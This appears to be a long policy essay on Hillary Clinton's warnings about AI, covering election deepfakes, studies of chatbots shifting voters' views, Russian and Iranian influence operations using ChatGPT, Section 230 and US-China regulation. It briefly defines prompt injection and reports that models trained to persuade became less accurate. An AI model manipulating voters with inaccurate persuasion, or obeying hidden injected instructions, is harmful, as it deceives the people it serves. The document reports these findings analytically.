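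David Agranovich of Meta, which owns Facebook, said his teams had removed about 250 influence operations. Russia, China and Iran still relied mostly on edited photographs and recycled footage, while scammers and spammers were the ones using deepfakes. He advised watching the scammers, because governments might copy them.

Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, thought fake video was only part of the danger. He argued that an extreme message used to repel some of the people who saw it, but that with AI a propagandist could write a different message for each of a million voters, and nobody else would see it. Anna Makanju of OpenAI replied that her company's tools did not allow this. She added that governments and companies were much better prepared than in 2016, when she worked on Russia at the White House.

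Chertoff also feared that people who had learned about deepfakes would dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing. Social media users dismissed real footage of Clinton in a similar way in September 2016. After she fell ill at a memorial ceremony, they claimed that the woman filmed walking out of her daughter's building that afternoon was a body double.

Schmidt described a demonstration in which a computer invented a Hispanic mother of two, then produced 500 variations of her, of different ages and backgrounds, who could all campaign for the same cause. He thought the problem would get much worse, perhaps not by November 2024 but "certainly in the next cycle".

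### The flood that did not come in 2024

Several speakers cited Slovakia, where a fake recording of a liberal party leader apparently plotting to rig the vote spread just before the September 2023 election. Gillian Tett of the Financial Times, who moderated the first panel, said the manipulation had seemingly succeeded. Dominika Hajdu, a Slovak researcher at the think tank GLOBSEC, questioned this because the recording was poor and the nationalist party that won had already been leading. She also said that about half of the roughly 70 pieces of AI content identified in the campaign had stayed online.

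According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" in the United States. The American Prospect (2026) concluded that the feared "AI apocalypse" did not arrive and that the fakes voters encountered had limited impact. It gave the example of a recorded phone call before the New Hampshire primary, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told people to save their vote for November.

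Counts from that year are consistent with this. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Meta reported that, during major elections, AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. None of these counts covers private messages well, and Watts expected the most harm there.

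Russian propagandists still hired actors in 2024. According to Microsoft, a Russian group used an actor in a video that falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring a girl in a hit-and-run accident. American intelligence agencies also said Russia was behind a staged video of someone tearing up postal ballots in Pennsylvania. Clinton was right that AI had made actors unnecessary for imitating her, but propagandists could still use any actor to play an unknown accuser.

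People who warned about deepfakes can plausibly argue that their warnings helped, though this is hard to test. OpenAI said it refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election, and officials exposed the Pennsylvania video within a day or so. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone determined to make a fake could use an unrestricted program. The American Prospect mentions two other reasons deepfakes had limited effect, both temporary: AI images still had visible faults, such as hands with extra fingers, and campaign staff feared that voters would punish them for using the technology.

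### Persuasion without fake video

Clinton assumes that convincing video is much more dangerous than older kinds of lies. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this by presenting Americans with an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text were about as convincing. The videos were lower in quality than those available now, so the result may understate the current danger. It still suggests that people believe a false story largely for reasons other than seeing it on video.

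Later research found a stronger effect from conversations with AI. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model before the 2024 election. A pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual estimate for a political advertisement, while a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

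In a Science paper published the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. That counts against Chertoff's fear of personalized messages, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Both research teams paid participants to have a political conversation, which most voters would avoid. But if campaigns can get voters to talk to a chatbot, they can change some minds without using deepfakes.

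### The 2026 midterms and foreign campaigns

Schmidt's "next cycle" ended with the midterm elections of November 2026, and by then campaigns had become much less hesitant to use AI. In early October, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reported that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Later that month the count had passed 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which cited the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads.

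James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. PolitiFact described six advertisements by Citizens for Sanity, including one in which a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Another video showed him reading tweets. Farid told KEYT that he missed the faint AI label in the corner when he first watched it. He thought the video could be deceptive even if the tweets were real, because seeing a candidate read them has a different effect.

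Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The advertisements were not enough to save the party that relied on them most, but the result doesn't show that they had no effect, since nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' worry that voters would start to doubt real footage, a harm that election results don't measure.

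Clinton predicted the technology well, but she had talked mostly about foreign enemies working in secret, while the big spenders on AI fakes in 2026 were American political groups buying advertisements.

Foreign governments were also using AI, in less spectacular ways. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the Russians ran a bogus research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local people they recruited wrote much of the centre's research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them.

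The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used AI to write social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so its account may miss the most sophisticated work. In both campaigns, AI mostly produced text, and the deception depended on false identities much like those the Internet Research Agency used against Clinton ten years earlier.

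## The rules she asks for in the United States and with China

In 2017 Clinton wanted a commission to advise the president on AI. She has since backed stronger proposals, including lawsuits against online platforms, agencies to oversee AI companies, and cooperation with China. She backed them at different times, in interviews and one joint statement, and they don't form a single plan.

### The Institute of Global Politics

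Clinton joined Columbia in early 2023. That October, she and Keren Yarhi-Milo, the dean of its School of International and Public Affairs, launched the IGP to bring researchers together with people who have worked in government and business. Yarhi-Milo is a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries' intentions. They also teach a course called Inside the Situation Room. Clinton mentioned it in a June 2026 conversation with David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

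Clinton leaves the institute's research on AI to others. Camille François, who led much of it, had earlier helped the Senate investigate the Internet Research Agency. In February 2024 the institute and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gathered about 40 specialists to discuss open models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own computers.

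The paper that followed, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), treats openness as a matter of degree. For example, a developer may release the weights but keep the training data secret. The paper therefore describes each component separately, which would help a legislator who wanted to restrict one kind of release without banning the rest.

A second meeting in November 2024 led to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). The participants concluded that openness can make AI safer, because outsiders can examine a model and fix its faults without asking the company that built it. They also found gaps, such as too few safety tests in languages other than English and weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read.

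The IGP also incubated ROOST, a non-profit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million from backers including Google and OpenAI. ROOST gives away software for finding harmful material, such as images of child abuse, so that small platforms that want to moderate their users' posts don't have to build their own. Clinton favours legal liability for companies that don't want to moderate.

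### Repealing Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Bill Clinton signed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libelled on Facebook can sue the person who wrote the post, but not Facebook. The section also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. It does not protect them from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

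In April 2022 Clinton complained that platforms had "amplified disinformation and extremism with no accountability". She urged the European Union to pass its Digital Services Act, which it did that year. The act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue.

In October 2024, Clinton told CNN's Michael Smerconish that Congress should be "repealing something called Section 230". She said legislators had thought of platforms as "just pass-throughs", which she called "an overly simple view". She added that if the companies "don't moderate and monitor the content, we lose total control". Her reasoning is that a company facing lawsuits would spend more on moderation.

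Conservative critics took "we lose total control" as an admission that she wanted to control speech. That reading is uncharitable, because she was talking about what social media does to children, although she did want platforms to remove more content. Trump had also demanded the repeal of Section 230, in 2020, because he thought platforms removed too much.

Both of them may have misjudged what repeal would do. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be sued over a user's post because it moderated its message boards. A federal court had earlier ruled for CompuServe, a rival that did not review what users posted. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that companies could moderate without being punished for it. If courts went back to the old rule, repeal would reward platforms for not moderating, the opposite of what Clinton wants. Advertisers would still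 object to a site full of scams and abuse, so large platforms probably wouldn't stop moderating altogether.

Repeal also matters only when a post is unlawful, and the First Amendment protects many political lies. To win a defamation suit over the fake video of her endorsing DeSantis, Clinton would have had to persuade a court that appearing to praise a Republican damaged her reputation, and that the publisher knew the video was false or didn't care. Repeal would do even less about chatbots, because Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said it was never meant to cover what a company's own AI produces.

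A narrower law already addresses some of the abuse of women that Clinton described at Columbia in 2024. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Its specific scope and deadline make clear what platforms must do.

In September 2024 Clinton also suggested to MSNBC's Rachel Maddow that civil or even criminal charges against some Americans who spread propaganda might be a better deterrent than indicting Russians, who rarely stand trial. Prosecutors can already charge someone who secretly works for a foreign government, but charging people who merely repeat the Russian government's claims would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

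### The former foreign ministers' statement

Clinton belongs to the Aspen Ministers Forum, a group of former foreign ministers founded by former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. Clinton and 21 others signed a statement on AI, which the Aspen Institute posted online and Blaze News' *Hillary Clinton and others call for 'international cooperation' on artificial intelligence* quoted at length. The signers applauded the "recent launch" of a United Nations advisory body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres announced that body in October 2023, so the statement probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024.

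They called for national agencies and an international one to increase "capacity and oversight in AI governance". They also wanted an international organisation to fund, coordinate and carry out AI safety research, including research that regulators could use. They admitted they were "by no means experts" on AI and offered to brief their own governments and bodies such as the UN and the European Union.

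Governments have since built some of this. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and the UN created a scientific panel on AI. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Security Council in September 2026 alongside Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI." But the panel only gives advice, and in 2024 the advisory body that the ministers had applauded decided not to recommend an international agency for the time being.

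An agency of that kind would need something to inspect. Clinton told Remnick that when American and Iranian negotiators met over Iran's nuclear programme, both sides brought nuclear physicists. She was criticising Trump's diplomacy and did not mention AI, but the comparison is useful. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, since training the largest models takes enormous numbers of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would have far more trouble detecting a better algorithm, which might let a laboratory do the same work with fewer of them.

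### Voluntary standards

In mid-September 2026, Clinton said the United States should "enlist the Chinese" in regulating AI and that voluntary industry standards were not enough, according to a news aggregator's summary. Because this account is secondhand, the details of her argument are uncertain.

Decent evidence supports the second claim. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to promise, among other things, to test their models and protect them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed they had kept these promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and 11 companies scored zero on securing their model weights. Some may have had good security they chose not to describe, but outsiders can't check a promise if the company publishes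 nothing about it.

Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, made a similar case in an interview quoted in The Contrarian's *The Guardrails We Need, from a Governor and a National Security Icon* (2026). She refused to take Trump's or technology leaders' word on something so important and called for "very serious regulation".

Clinton's low opinion of the companies would give her another reason to want binding rules. She didn't discuss AI with Remnick, but she told him that technology companies had been "so disappointing" in aligning themselves with Trump. She said a company gets a government contract if it supports him, and called such deals "nothing but bribes".

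That view raises a problem for the agencies she has endorsed. If the president already trades contracts for support, as Clinton believes, he could do the same with permission to release a model once a regulator has the power to block one. Congress could reduce this risk by writing specific tests into the law, giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms and letting companies appeal to a court. The ministers' call for more "capacity and oversight" is too general to settle whether a regulator would have these safeguards.

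### China and Trump's case against regulation

Trump argues that regulating AI would let China overtake the United States, and he has repeatedly said that whichever country leads in it "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). KWHN's *Obama Calls For Federal AI Regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal of guardrails with Obama's call for federal action. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

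The effect on the AI race with China depends largely on the rule. A long pause in training by American companies alone could well help China. Requiring them to test a model for a few weeks before release would set them back much less, and making Facebook liable for its users' posts would have almost no effect on the race. Trump himself accepted a rule for platforms when he signed the Take It Down Act.

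Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026) that the country could do both. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks stronger regulation is urgent but concedes that competition with China makes it harder to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026). That is a good reason to want the rules to cover China too, since an American company has less to lose from a limit that also binds its Chinese rivals.

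The obvious problem is that each government blames the other. ABC News reported that Washington accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, while Beijing accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". In a September 2026 essay in favour of slowing AI down, Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

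Clinton would face the same problem. A government that hopes for China's help has to decide whether to keep the chip restrictions, which Beijing resents and many American AI safety advocates consider essential.

Samm Sacks, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but was unnecessary at first. She thought Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Washington the following week, needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, also wanted more dialogue. Biden and Xi set a precedent for a small agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't require either country to slow AI development or admit inspectors, so it is weak evidence that they would accept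 limits on training.

Harris asks for more than Sacks does. In Seoul on 14 October, she said of the chance to put safeguards in place, "My concern is that the window is shutting" (Shim, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*, 2026). She proposed a federal oversight body and a treaty (KWHN, *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards*, 2026). Her proposals are close to what the former foreign ministers wanted.

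### The charge that regulation protects large companies

Some critics think the companies asking for regulation expect to profit from it. In *Hillary Clinton Explains AI Dangers, and I Am Persuaded Now*, a sarcastic column for the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) accused Clinton and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman of doing the bidding of Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that they wanted the government to "create a moat" around the two companies by treating open models as the real danger. Hoffman, at least, has had a financial interest, since he was an early backer of OpenAI. Strom did not quote Clinton or Hoffman, so his column is poor evidence of what Clinton proposed.

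The objection deserves an answer whatever she said, because a company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing that would ruin a start-up. Such rules would be especially hard on open models. A developer who has released a model's weights can't monitor how people use them or take them back, so a law that required either would in effect ban open release. Strom added that open models had played no part in the hacking incidents that alarmed people that summer. He also reproduced a post pointing out that Hugging Face, which hosts such models and was a victim of one attack, had used open models to defend itself.

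The point about defence is strong and agrees with what the IGP's own participants concluded in 2024. The clean record is less convincing, because nobody sees most of what people do with a downloaded copy of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI can find out when their models misbehave because the models run on computers the companies monitor.

Legislators can also write rules that apply mainly to the largest companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers only developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have little effect on a small company building on someone else's model. Such thresholds don't fully resolve Strom's objection, since a well-funded developer of open models could still cross them, but they make it much less likely that regulation would shield two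 companies from competition.

### Clinton's remarks in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Clinton told the annual meeting of the Little Rock Regional Chamber, a business group in Arkansas, that America was not "stepping up to the plate" on guardrails for AI (Platt, 2026, *US is not ‘stepping up to the plate’ on AI guardrails*). The word is popular with politicians partly because it commits them to little. It can mean anything from a label on a campaign advertisement to a ban on training larger models.

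The same day, Bolt (2026) reported in *Hillary Clinton Says Space-Based AI Data Centers Are 'Crazy Talk'* that she had dismissed a plan, associated with Elon Musk's SpaceX, to put data centres in orbit. They would have nearly constant sunlight for power, but they are expensive to launch, hard to repair, and can shed heat only by radiating it away. Google has also planned test satellites, so engineers outside SpaceX think the idea is worth trying. Her remark was an opinion about technology and doesn't add to her case for regulation.

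Her complaint about guardrails fairly described federal law. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found legislators more willing to regulate in September 2026 but warned that regulation might take a while. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. To enact any of them, Congress would need Trump's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
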